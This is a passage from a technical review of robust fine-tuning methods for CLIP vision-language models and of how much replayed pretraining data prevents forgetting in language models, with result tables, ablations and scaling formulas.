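The table gives their results for CLIP ViT-B/16, a medium-sized model, averaged over five runs. The iWildCam scores are F1 averaged over species, and the OOD score for FMoW is accuracy in the worst region.

| Method | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
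| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 | 57.9 | 48.6 | 35.3 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |

FLYP scored 5.4 points higher than standard fine-tuning on ImageNet's OOD tests, and its ID accuracy was no lower. It had no OOD advantage over LP-FT on ImageNet, and its slight leads on the other two datasets were within the reported uncertainty. Across all seven OOD test sets, FLYP averaged 54.0 and LP-FT 53.9. At this model size, FLYP's advantage over LP-FT was clearer in ID accuracy on ImageNet and iWildCam.

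The paper's abstract reports that FLYP beats LP-FT by more than one point both ID and OOD. The OOD gain appears only after model averaging, which interpolates between the weights before and after fine-tuning, as *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposed. On ImageNet, averaging raised OOD accuracy from 60.2 to 63.2 for FLYP, from 60.5 to 61.8 for LP-FT, and from 54.8 to 61.3 for standard fine-tuning. FLYP's lead over standard fine-tuning therefore shrank from 5.4 points to 1.9. On iWildCam, averaging raised FLYP's OOD score from 35.6 to 37.1.

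FLYP also did well with very little data. In one test, models classified sentences shown as images as positive or negative. With 32 examples per class, FLYP reached 68.0%, while LP-FT reached 63.6% and the zero-shot model 60.5%. With four examples per class, FLYP reached 61.3% and LP-FT 60.9%. In detecting tumor tissue on pathology slides, FLYP led standard fine-tuning by 3.8 points with four examples per class and by 1.2 with 32, but the four-example scores varied a lot across 50 repeated draws.

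Later reruns suggest that FLYP's OOD benefit depends on the model. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet's OOD sets, where FLYP scored 71.4, standard fine-tuning 66.0 and LP-FT 64.1. With ResNet-50, an older convolutional design, the same three methods scored 42.7, 42.0 and 41.6. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) trained every method under the same protocol and found smaller benefits. FLYP beat standard fine-tuning by 2.2 OOD points on ViT-B/16 but did slightly worse on ResNet-50, with 41.1 against 41.6.

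### Testing the explanation

Goyal and colleagues hypothesized that FLYP works because its loss exactly matches the pretraining loss. They tested this by changing one part of the method at a time.

| Change to FLYP | Dataset | Change in ID score | Change in OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss, both encoders still trained | iWildCam | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Text encoder frozen | iWildCam | −2.5 | −1.3 |
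| Captions of the same class masked out of the loss | Pathology slides | −1.3 | not tested |
| One caption template instead of 80 | ImageNet | none | none |
| Cross-entropy added with equal weight | iWildCam | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Cross-entropy added with equal weight | FMoW | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Batch size halved | ImageNet | about the same | −1.0 |

Cross-entropy with both encoders trained did much worse than FLYP on ImageNet, so FLYP's gains don't come only from training the text encoder or using the relations between class names. Varied captions don't explain the gains either, since a single template was enough. Freezing the text encoder hurt performance, so the contrastive loss works best when both encoders are trained. The OOD differences on iWildCam are weaker evidence, because FLYP's OOD score there had an uncertainty of 1.2 points.

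When a batch contains several images of dogs, the contrastive loss counts the other dogs' captions as wrong answers for each image. Goyal and colleagues expected that masking out these collisions would help, but accuracy dropped. They took this as a sign that even small departures from pretraining do harm.

But the collisions are less harmful than they appear. Suppose there is one caption template and the batch contains $n_c$ captions of class c. For an image of class y, write $s_c$ for its similarity to the caption of class c. The image's half of the loss is then

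$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y/\tau}}{\sum_c n_c\, e^{s_c/\tau}} = \log n_y - \log\frac{n_y\, e^{s_y/\tau}}{\sum_c n_c\, e^{s_c/\tau}}.$$

The term $\log n_y$ is constant, so it has no gradient. The rest is ordinary cross-entropy over the classes in the batch, with each class weighted by how often it occurs. If masking removes the duplicates from the denominator, it leaves one correct caption and about 128 wrong ones in a two-class batch of 256. In that case, masking creates its own imbalance, and the lower score need not mean that an exact match with pretraining is important.

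The same formula shows that FLYP differs in two ways from cross-entropy with both encoders trained. First, only classes present in the batch compete, which is about 400 of the 1,000 for a random ImageNet batch of 512. Second, the contrastive loss has another half, which trains the model to pick the image that fits a given caption. None of the ablations separates these two differences, so either could explain the gain without any special benefit from matching the pretraining loss.

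Adding cross-entropy to the contrastive loss generally made FLYP perform worse, whereas GPT-1 added its pretraining loss to a supervised loss. The FLYP result fits the matching hypothesis, but it would also follow if the contrastive loss were simply better for classification. Contrastively fine-tuning a model pretrained with a different loss could separate the two explanations. If the match is what matters, the contrastive loss should lose its advantage on that model. Goyal and colleagues did not run this test, and they describe the reason for FLYP's success as an open question.

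Some evidence suggests that a contrastive loss does not produce robustness by itself. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) examined several models trained contrastively on ImageNet images without captions. They had little or no effective robustness, meaning their OOD accuracy was about what their ID accuracy would predict. These models differ from CLIP in their data and in lacking text, so the comparison is more relevant to how CLIP became robust than to how to fine-tune it.

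*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a later paper that shares FLYP's name, argues for matching the pretraining data distribution as well as the loss. It concerns adversarial robustness, or accuracy on images slightly altered to fool the model. Its basic method averaged 20.1% accuracy under attack across 14 datasets, compared with 18.3% for an earlier method.

### Rival explanations

A simpler explanation for OOD losses is that fine-tuning changes the image embeddings too much. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, measured how similar the embeddings' overall arrangement was before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. Standard fine-tuning reduced the similarity to 0.40. They then kept ordinary cross-entropy but added the penalty

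$$\lambda\, \lVert f_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x) - f_{\mathrm{pretrained}}(x) \rVert^2$$

on each training image x. The similarity stayed at about 1.00. ID accuracy was 82.8 and OOD accuracy 64.5, compared with 82.6 and 60.6 for FLYP. (These OOD averages leave out ObjectNet, the test set with objects in unusual positions.) So a model can become much more robust than FLYP without using the pretraining loss or training the text encoder at all.

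The penalty works less well when the pretrained model has learned little about the task. On iWildCam, where the zero-shot model scores only 11, Morelli and colleagues' penalty gave an OOD score of 34.7, below FLYP's 36.6. On FMoW, it beat FLYP by 42.8 to 40.1. Their full method, SAE-FT, first uses a separate network to break each embedding down into recognizable features, such as "ladder" or "red paint". It then lets fine-tuning strengthen or weaken the features already active in an image, but penalizes activating new ones. SAE-FT raised the iWildCam OOD score to 38.1 and made almost no difference on ImageNet.

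Self-distillation can also provide some of FLYP's benefit. Oh and colleagues trained CLIP to imitate a slowly moving average of its own weights that starts from the pretrained model. With cross-entropy, this raised OOD accuracy across all five ImageNet test sets from 57.5% to 60.7%, compared with 59.4% for the contrastive loss alone. Combining the contrastive loss with self-distillation gave 62.3%. The contrastive loss therefore added 1.6 points to self-distillation, less than the 4.2 points that separate FLYP from standard fine-tuning in Goyal and colleagues' overall average.

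Oh and colleagues also offer some theory. They prove an upper bound on OOD error for a binary classifier, which has roughly the form

$$\text{OOD error} \le \text{ID calibration error} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{sampling error}.$$

Calibration error is the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and d is the number of features. $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix, which is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others. Δ is the combined error of the best single predictor on the two kinds of data. The bound is lower for models with well-calibrated confidence and varied features.

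Their full method, CaRot, combines the contrastive loss and self-distillation with a penalty that encourages varied features. It reached 62.6 OOD and reduced OOD calibration error to 0.08, from 0.18 for FLYP and 0.22 for standard fine-tuning. The proof assumes that each feature has the same distribution in both kinds of data and that every pair of features is jointly Gaussian, which are strong assumptions for real images. The pretraining loss does not appear in the bound, so the theory gives no particular reason to use that loss for fine-tuning.

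Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning makes CLIP lose its ability to recognize context, such as background, style and viewpoint. Their method, CAR-FT, uses a KL penalty to keep the model's predictions about context close to those of the pretrained model.

A model fine-tuned with FLYP can still learn shortcuts. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, fine-tuned CLIP with FLYP on ImageNet and tested it on pictures of land birds and water birds. Accuracy fell for land birds over water and water birds over land, which suggests that the model had come to rely more on backgrounds. StarFT adds captions such as "a photo of a dog in the mountains" and keeps the model's responses to them close to the pretrained model's. In the bird test, this raised accuracy on the worst group by 14.3 points, although the model had not trained on any of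 the bird data.

### FLYP's successors

FLYP had the best published iWildCam scores in 2022, but newer methods have overtaken it on most of these benchmarks. The table covers ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, with OOD accuracy averaged over the four test sets that nearly all the papers share. Among its methods, ARF (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Anchor-based Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language Models*) adds more detailed captions and web images to FLYP. DiVE, from Suzuki and colleagues, adds a constraint on how embeddings may move. FRR-FT, from Yuan and colleagues, keeps the model's outputs on distorted training images close to the pretrained model's, and trains it to give the same answer for an image before and after distortion.

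| Method | Loss on the labels | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| FLYP | contrastive | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| ARF | contrastive | 82.7 | 62.6 |
| FRR-FT | cross-entropy | 83.3 | 63.0 |
| FLYP with model averaging | contrastive | 82.9 | 63.7 |
| CaRot | contrastive | 83.1 | 64.0 |
| StarFT | contrastive | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on embedding changes | cross-entropy | 82.8 | 64.5 |
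| SAE-FT | cross-entropy | 82.9 | 64.6 |
| DiVE | contrastive | 82.5 | 64.7 |

The last four methods are within 0.3 OOD points of one another, and two of them use cross-entropy, so most of the difference from plain FLYP comes from limiting how far the model moves, regardless of the loss used on the labels. Model averaging alone brings FLYP to within about a point of the best methods.

The contrastive loss may still matter more on iWildCam, where the model has much to learn. DiVE scored 53.1 ID and 37.2 OOD, while SAE-FT scored 49.6 and 38.1. Small differences between papers mean little on this dataset, since Goyal and colleagues report 52.2 ID for FLYP and Kim and colleagues report 48.5. CaRot did badly in Kim and colleagues' comparison, with OOD scores of 29.2 on iWildCam and 26.8 on FMoW. They attribute this to its self-distillation, which keeps the model close to a pretrained version that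 is poor at these tasks.

### Forgetting on unrelated tasks

The OOD tests above don't measure forgetting, because they all use the classes from fine-tuning. To measure it, Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then tested it, without further training, on ten other datasets, which included images of flowers, food, aircraft and textures, as well as satellite images.

| Method | ImageNet ID | Average of ten unrelated datasets |
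|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 66.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 | 35.7 |
| FLYP | 82.2 | 49.5 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 51.0 |
| ARF | 82.7 | 55.6 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 63.7 |

FLYP lost 16.5 points, about half as much as standard fine-tuning but slightly more than LP-FT. Han and colleagues found a similar drop, from 66.6 to 48.6. The losses were very uneven in Suzuki and colleagues' tests, where accuracy fell only from 88.0 to 87.6 on common objects, but from 71.0 to 39.7 on flowers and from 24.3 to 8.0 on aircraft types. This pattern fits the earlier account of gradients, because ImageNet captions rarely require the model to distinguish one aircraft type from another.

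Zero-shot tests can exaggerate how much the image encoder has forgotten, because they fail when the image embeddings no longer line up with the text embeddings, even if the information is still there. This affects standard fine-tuning and LP-FT most, since they change only the image encoder. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* by training a new linear classifier on the image features before and after fine-tuning and comparing its accuracy. They tested six methods on ten tasks with a smaller CLIP model. All six caused forgetting, including FLYP, so misalignment cannot explain all of the forgetting. Weight regularization caused the least.

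Han and colleagues blame the lack of detail in FLYP's captions. A pretraining caption might describe a meerkat resting in the sand, but FLYP's captions only name the animal, so an image embedding can lose everything except the class without increasing the loss. They tested this by having another model write a fuller caption for each ImageNet photo and adding a second contrastive loss on those captions. Average accuracy on the unrelated tasks rose from 48.6 to 54.3, with no change in ImageNet accuracy. The method replayed no pretraining data, although the captioning model added knowledge from its own training.

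Replaying web data had a similar effect. Han and colleagues searched for captions related to the ImageNet photos in CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned web images that resembles CLIP's pretraining data. Training on the matching image-caption pairs raised the average to 53.6, and ARF, which uses both remedies, raised it to 55.6.

When Suzuki and colleagues combined FLYP with CC3M replay on FMoW, the average on unrelated tasks rose from 45.1 to 63.0, close to the original 66.0, and ID accuracy stayed about the same (68.7 vs. 68.6). On iWildCam, the average on unrelated tasks rose from 51.0 to 62.3, while the ID score dropped from 52.2 to 48.5. Replay may not have caused that drop, since Kim and colleagues also report 48.5 for FLYP without replay.

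DiVE uses the same web images, but penalizes differences in how the image and caption embeddings have moved since pretraining. If every embedding moves by the same amount in the same direction, their relative positions stay the same. With CC3M, this kept the average on unrelated tasks at 63.7 after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The average was 55.2 with 8,000 captioned images and 62.2 with 118,000, so a small fraction of CC3M's size was enough for most of the benefit.

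## How much replayed pretraining data prevents forgetting

Replaying web images restored much of what CLIP lost in fine-tuning. But replay requires more computation or, if computation is fixed, leaves room for fewer new examples, so developers want the smallest replay fraction that works. For language models, researchers recommend or use fractions from 1% to 60%. Much of this range comes from differences in the amount of new data. Fine-tuning may involve a few hundred thousand tokens, while continual pretraining, in which developers keep pretraining a finished model on a large new corpus, can involve trillions.

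### Why a small fraction can be enough

With a replay fraction of p, training minimizes the mixture loss from earlier, $(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}$. Dividing by 1 − p changes the scale of this loss but not the weights that minimize it, so training on the mixture has the same minimum as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}} + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}.$$

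Replay therefore acts as a regularizer, with the pretraining loss as the penalty. The penalty's weight is about 0.01 at a replay fraction of 1%, 0.05 at 5%, and 1 at 50%.

A weight of 0.01 looks too small to matter, but its effect depends on how strongly the new data pull. Suppose that along one direction in weight space the fine-tuning loss is ½k(w − 1)² and the pretraining loss is ½hw², so that fine-tuning pulls w toward 1 and pretraining holds it at 0. The mixture's minimum is at

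$$w = \frac{(1-p)k}{(1-p)k + ph}.$$

With p = 1% and k = h, w is 0.99, so replay makes almost no difference. If the fine-tuning data constrain this direction a thousand times more weakly than the pretraining data do, w is only 0.09. A small amount of replay can thus block most of the change in directions that the fine-tuning data constrain weakly, while barely limiting change in directions that they constrain strongly.

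*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes another simple model, which blends an old distribution of text with a new one. If all the training data are new, the old component's share in the best fit is zero, even though the model could represent the old distribution perfectly. Replay prevents this only if old samples enter the training data. If they make up a fraction p of the data, the old component's share in the best fit is also p.

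Such a blend gives every old text at least p times the probability that the old component alone would give it, so the loss on the whole text can rise by at most log(1/p), which is 4.6 for p = 1%. For a 1,024-token text, that is 0.0045 per token. Without replay, the increase has no such limit. The calculation assumes that the model has enough capacity to represent both distributions and that training finds the best fit, and both assumptions can fail for real models.

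### Fine-tuning with up to 5% replay

Bethune and colleagues did the largest controlled test, with 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained five GPT-2-style models, with 41, 109, 334 and 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters, on the web corpus RedPajamaV2, using roughly 100 tokens per parameter. They fine-tuned each model on 12 domains from the Pile, a public collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, emails, court opinions and mathematics exercises. For each domain they used datasets of five sizes, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and replay fractions of 0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%.

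Each run lasted 12,000 steps, long enough for the model to go through a small dataset many times. The training loss fell toward zero as the model memorized the data. On unseen text from the same domain, the loss fell at first and then rose. Bethune and colleagues used the model from the point where this loss was lowest, as a developer who stops training early would. The pretraining loss rose throughout fine-tuning, so stopping at that point limited the forgetting but did not prevent it.

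Replay slowed the rise in pretraining loss. In the paper's main illustration, p = 1% kept that loss nearly flat, and the model reached about the same lowest loss on the new domain as it did without replay, although it took more steps. In some settings, replay also slightly improved results on the new domain. Without replay, some of the small models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress when fine-tuned on arXiv papers.

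The absolute amount of replayed text was small. In one run with p = 1%, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining data when it reached the bottom of the U, after about 1,800 steps of 32 texts with 1,024 tokens each. Bethune and colleagues normally drew fresh pretraining text, but for the 41-million-parameter model on arXiv they also tried a limited pool of between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. A small pool was enough when the fine-tuning dataset was also small. With a large dataset, the model trained for longer, repeated the pool many times and began to memorize it, and the pretraining loss rose. The number of different tokens replayed therefore matters as well as the fraction.

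### A formula for forgetting

Bethune and colleagues fitted one formula per domain to the pretraining loss after fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D_{\mathrm{ft}}^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}^{0}$ is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning.
- $D_{\mathrm{ft}}$ is the number of different fine-tuning tokens available. More of them means more steps before the bottom of the U, and so more drift. The exponent β sets how fast forgetting grows with the dataset.
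- N is the number of parameters, and α sets how fast forgetting shrinks as the model grows.
- p is the replay fraction, and B measures how effective replay is. In this formula, replay reduces forgetting as much as multiplying the model's size by 1 + Bp would.
- A sets the overall scale of forgetting in the domain.
- E is a constant rise that does not depend on the model, the dataset or the replay fraction.

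For arXiv, the fitted values are A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. For the model with 334 million parameters and a dataset of 3 million tokens, the numerator without replay is 1,523 × (3 × 10⁶)^0.30, or about 133,600. The denominator is (3.34 × 10⁸)^0.74, or about 2.03 million, so the middle term is 0.066. At p = 1%, 1 + Bp is 6.44, which divides the term by 6.44^0.74, or 3.97, and reduces it to 0.017. At p = 5%, 1 + Bp is 28.2, and the term falls to 0.006.

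The same calculation for three other domains gives the values below.

| Domain | Middle term, no replay | 1% replay | 5% replay | Constant E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 0.136 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| GitHub code | 0.074 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| arXiv papers | 0.066 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Wikipedia | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

On arXiv, 1% replay removes three quarters of the middle term. The total rise in pretraining loss, which also includes E, falls by only 39%, from 0.126 to 0.077, and is still 0.066 at 5% replay. On Wikipedia, 1% replay removes only half of a middle term that was already small. Bethune and colleagues nevertheless summarize their results by saying that 1% replay prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set.

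Whether E counts as forgetting depends on the purpose of the measurement. Bethune and colleagues explain that E would remain even if the developer trained only on pretraining data. Pretraining ends with a very low learning rate, which helps the model settle, and fine-tuning at a higher constant rate partly undoes this. E therefore comes mostly from restarting training, not from the new data. The headline claim holds fairly well for the damage caused by new data, at least for the larger models, but it does not mean that a model fine-tuned with 1% replay predicts web text as well as it did before.

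The formula fits the measured losses with an average error of 0.49%. For a loss of about 3, that is an error of 0.015, nearly as large as arXiv's whole middle term at 1% replay. The formula is therefore reliable for the broad pattern but less so for small differences between low replay fractions. It also extrapolates reasonably well within the range of the experiments. When Bethune and colleagues fitted it only on models up to 334 million parameters and datasets up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the pretraining loss of the two larger models on 9 and 30 million tokens with an average error of 0.83%.

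### Larger fractions for continual pretraining

With hundreds of billions of new tokens, 1% replay still helps a lot, but much more forgetting remains. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They then continued training on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, another English collection with similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. They kept the total token count fixed, so each replayed token replaced a new one. Before the continued training, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17.

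| Replay fraction | Pile loss after SlimPajama | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss after German | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Trained from scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

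With SlimPajama, 1% replay removed two thirds of the forgetting. With German, it removed about half, and pretraining loss still rose by 0.66, more than twice the rise SlimPajama caused without replay. Raising replay from 25% to 50% further reduced forgetting after German but increased the German loss by 0.06. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% for SlimPajama and 25% for German. With these fractions, their models nearly matched the average loss of a model trained from scratch on all the data, using much less compute. They also raised the learning rate back to its pretraining peak, which increases forgetting, so their fractions are not directly comparable with those from Bethune and colleagues' gentler fine-tuning.

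Developers have used even more replay in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that DeepSeek replayed 30% pretraining data while training a coding model on 6 trillion more tokens, and that another group used 60% in a final phase of 50 billion tokens.

Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, compared using computation for replay with using it for a larger model. They trained models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each, and added Arabic and Japanese in a longer version. They added replayed data to the new data without reducing the amount of new data, so higher replay fractions required more computation. They found that 25% replay was a better use of computation than a larger model, but that increasing replay from 25% to 50%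 was not.

More recent models show the same trade-off. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) continued pretraining Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model on about 12 billion tokens, using Nvidia's own pretraining data for replay. The last column of the table shows the average drop in accuracy across four groups of benchmarks, covering knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages.

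| New text | Replay fraction | Loss on new text | Rise in loss on old text | Drop on benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Legal | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Legal | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| German | 0% | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| German | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| German | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| German | 65% | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 |

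Thede and colleagues ran each setting once, so the small differences in the loss on new text may be noise. The harm from very high replay fractions is clearer, since this loss rose noticeably at 50% and 65%. In medical continual pretraining, *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports less forgetting and steadily weaker adaptation as replay rises from 0 to 50%. Training loss was misleading in that study because the replay mixture contained more familiar, easily predicted text. It ended near 1.68 with 30% replay and near 2.10 without replay, even though the model trained with replay had learned less medicine.

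### What determines the right fraction

Solving Bethune and colleagues' formula for p gives the replay fraction that keeps the middle term below a chosen value r:

$$p = \frac{1}{B}\left[\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{A\,D_{\mathrm{ft}}^{\beta}}{r}\right)^{1/\alpha} - 1\right].$$

For arXiv and r = 0.02, the formula gives these fractions:

| Parameters | 300,000 new tokens | 3 million | 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
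| 41 million | 2.8% | 7.3% | 19% |
| 334 million | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 1.27 billion | none | 0.06% | 0.4% |

The values above 5% go beyond what Bethune and colleagues tested. In the table, 1% is a rough middle value, but a small model with a lot of new data needs far more and the largest model needs less.

Distance between the old and new text is harder to turn into a rule, because in fine-tuning, greater distance increased forgetting but also made replay more effective. By the formula, bringing the middle term below 0.01 takes 0.4% replay for mathematics exercises and 2.8% for Wikipedia. One possible reason is that a model can easily tell mathematics exercises from web text, so learning one need not interfere much with predicting the other once both are in the training data.

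In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the more distant German text needed a larger fraction of replayed data. German web text is far more varied than mathematics exercises, and learning from 200 billion tokens of it takes much more of a model's capacity. More distant data may therefore require more replay mainly when the model also has a lot to learn from it.

The evidence on model size is mixed too. According to the arXiv formula, a model 24 times as large should forget about a tenth as much. But when Ibrahim and colleagues moved from 405 million to 10 billion parameters, forgetting on the Pile without replay fell only from 0.27 to 0.23. With 5% replay, it fell from 0.06 to 0.04. In Thede and colleagues' German runs without replay, loss on old text rose by 0.41 for the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron and by 0.44 for a 30-billion-parameter version, although the larger model uses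 only about 3 billion parameters per token. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites an older result by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting increased as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters.

A model's spare capacity may affect forgetting more than its size does. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes two 6-million-parameter models pretrained on English and then fine-tuned on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on old text. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, while the one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by losing some English. Across a range of models, replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did, but when two models had the same pretraining loss, the larger one still forgot less.

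Bethune and colleagues' numbers are a limited guide to current models because they used about 100 pretraining tokens per parameter throughout. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to keep running costs low. Such a model has less room for new material, so it may need more replay, or it may forget something whatever fraction of the fine-tuning data is replayed.

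The replay fraction also depends on which tokens a developer counts. *Forget About It* (2025) trained a model on mathematics and then on legal tasks, with mathematics making up 1%, 5% or 10% of the input tokens in the second stage. The legal examples had long prompts and short answers, and the loss covered only the answers, so mathematics supplied about 11%, 38% and 56% of the tokens that the model learned from. Two instruction-tuning projects that both report "1% replay" can therefore give the pretraining loss very different weights.

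For fine-tuning at intermediate scales, *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) reports that 5–10% replay was enough to preserve a 1.7-billion-parameter model's general knowledge while it learned a reasoning task. The paper tested only one model size and one kind of task. Since no published formula covers every case, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend short trial runs at several replay fractions. They found differences between fractions very early in training.

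### What an average loss can hide

A model can lose a rare ability during fine-tuning with almost no change in its pretraining loss, because that loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in ten thousand comes from text in a little-used programming language, and fine-tuning raises the loss on this text by 2, enough to ruin the model's predictions. The average pretraining loss would rise by only 0.0002. Replay might not preserve the ability, because a sample of 600,000 tokens would contain only about 60 in that language, too few to teach the model much about it.

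Thede and colleagues measured forgetting separately for 14 sources of old text. A fixed replay fraction reduced forgetting for every source, but the sources with the most forgetting without replay were largely the same ones that had the most with it. In the German run with Nemotron, they fitted a line relating each source's forgetting with replay to its forgetting without replay. A slope of 1 means that the differences between sources are as large with replay as without it. The slope was 0.93 at 17% replay and 0.78 at 32%.

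Their remedy is to let the model's current losses determine what to replay. At each training step, the method works as follows:

1. Draw twice as many candidate texts as the batch can hold, half of them new and half old.
2. Score each new text by how much higher the current model's loss is than that of a specialist trained only on the new data. This estimates how much the model still has to learn.
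3. Score each old text by how much higher the current model's loss is than the original model's. This measures what the model has forgotten.
4. Train on the candidates with the highest scores, whether old or new.

Replay starts at zero, because the model has not yet forgotten anything, and rises to between 19% and 32% toward the end of training. On German text with Nemotron, replay averaged 24% of the training data, and the slope fell to 0.39. Average forgetting improved less. On legal text, the method averaged 21% replay and the loss on old text rose by 0.071, compared with 0.082 for a fixed 20% replay. The method requires training the specialist first and making an extra pass over the candidates at every step.

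Thede and colleagues' table also shows that replay limited the rise in loss on old text more than the drop in benchmark scores. On legal text, 10% replay removed 77% of the rise in loss but only 45% of the benchmark drop. The gap was similar for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on German, where 17% replay removed 92% of the rise in loss and 52% of the benchmark drop, though that replay data came from Nvidia's corpus rather than Qwen's own. A developer who tuned the replay fraction on loss alone would set it too low to protect the benchmarks.

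Loss can also overstate forgetting. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes models that first learned facts about invented people and then trained on new ones. Their loss on the old facts rose almost to that of a model that knew none of them, but they still got some of them right. Lucky guesses can also distort benchmark scores, so *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* corrects for them when counting forgotten questions.

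### When replay increases forgetting

Replay can even make forgetting worse. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* that this can happen in linear models that learn tasks one after another, even when the data contain no errors and a single set of weights would solve every task.

In a small example, a model multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds the results. It has already learned two old examples, A and B, which both have a correct output of 0, and all its weights are zero. It now has to learn a new example, C. Gradient descent moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the training data.

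| Example | Inputs | Correct output | After training on C alone | After training on C and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (old) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| B (old) | (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C (new) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Squared error on A and B** | | | **0.44** | **0.64** |

Training on C alone gives the weights (0, 1, 0). This makes the output for B wrong, because B shares an input with C, but doesn't affect the output for A. If the developer replays B, the weights become (−0.8, 1, −0.4). The output for B is then correct, but part of the correction comes from changing the first weight, which makes the output for A wrong. Replaying both A and B gives the weights (0, 1, −2) and no forgetting.

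The harm can be much larger if the spoiled example is common. Suppose A occurs in each of 100 earlier tasks and B in only one. The squared error per earlier task then averages 0.0044 without replay and 0.64 with B replayed. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the number of tasks grows, forgetting shrinks toward zero without replay but stays large if the developer replays the wrong example.

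Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also construct pairs of tasks for which replaying randomly chosen old examples increases forgetting on average. The two tasks in each pair are so close that training on the new one disturbs the old one only slightly, and the partial correction from replay does more harm than the original disturbance. They prove that replay does not increase forgetting, averaged over possible true solutions, if the tasks are far enough apart in a precise geometric sense. Replay also does not increase forgetting if training without it would cause none.

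They found similar behavior in small neural networks. One network learned to tell handwritten 0s from 6s and then 1s from 7s. Replaying two old examples increased forgetting, and replay began to help only with four or more. When another network learned 0s and 1s first and then 6s and 7s, replay helped from the start.

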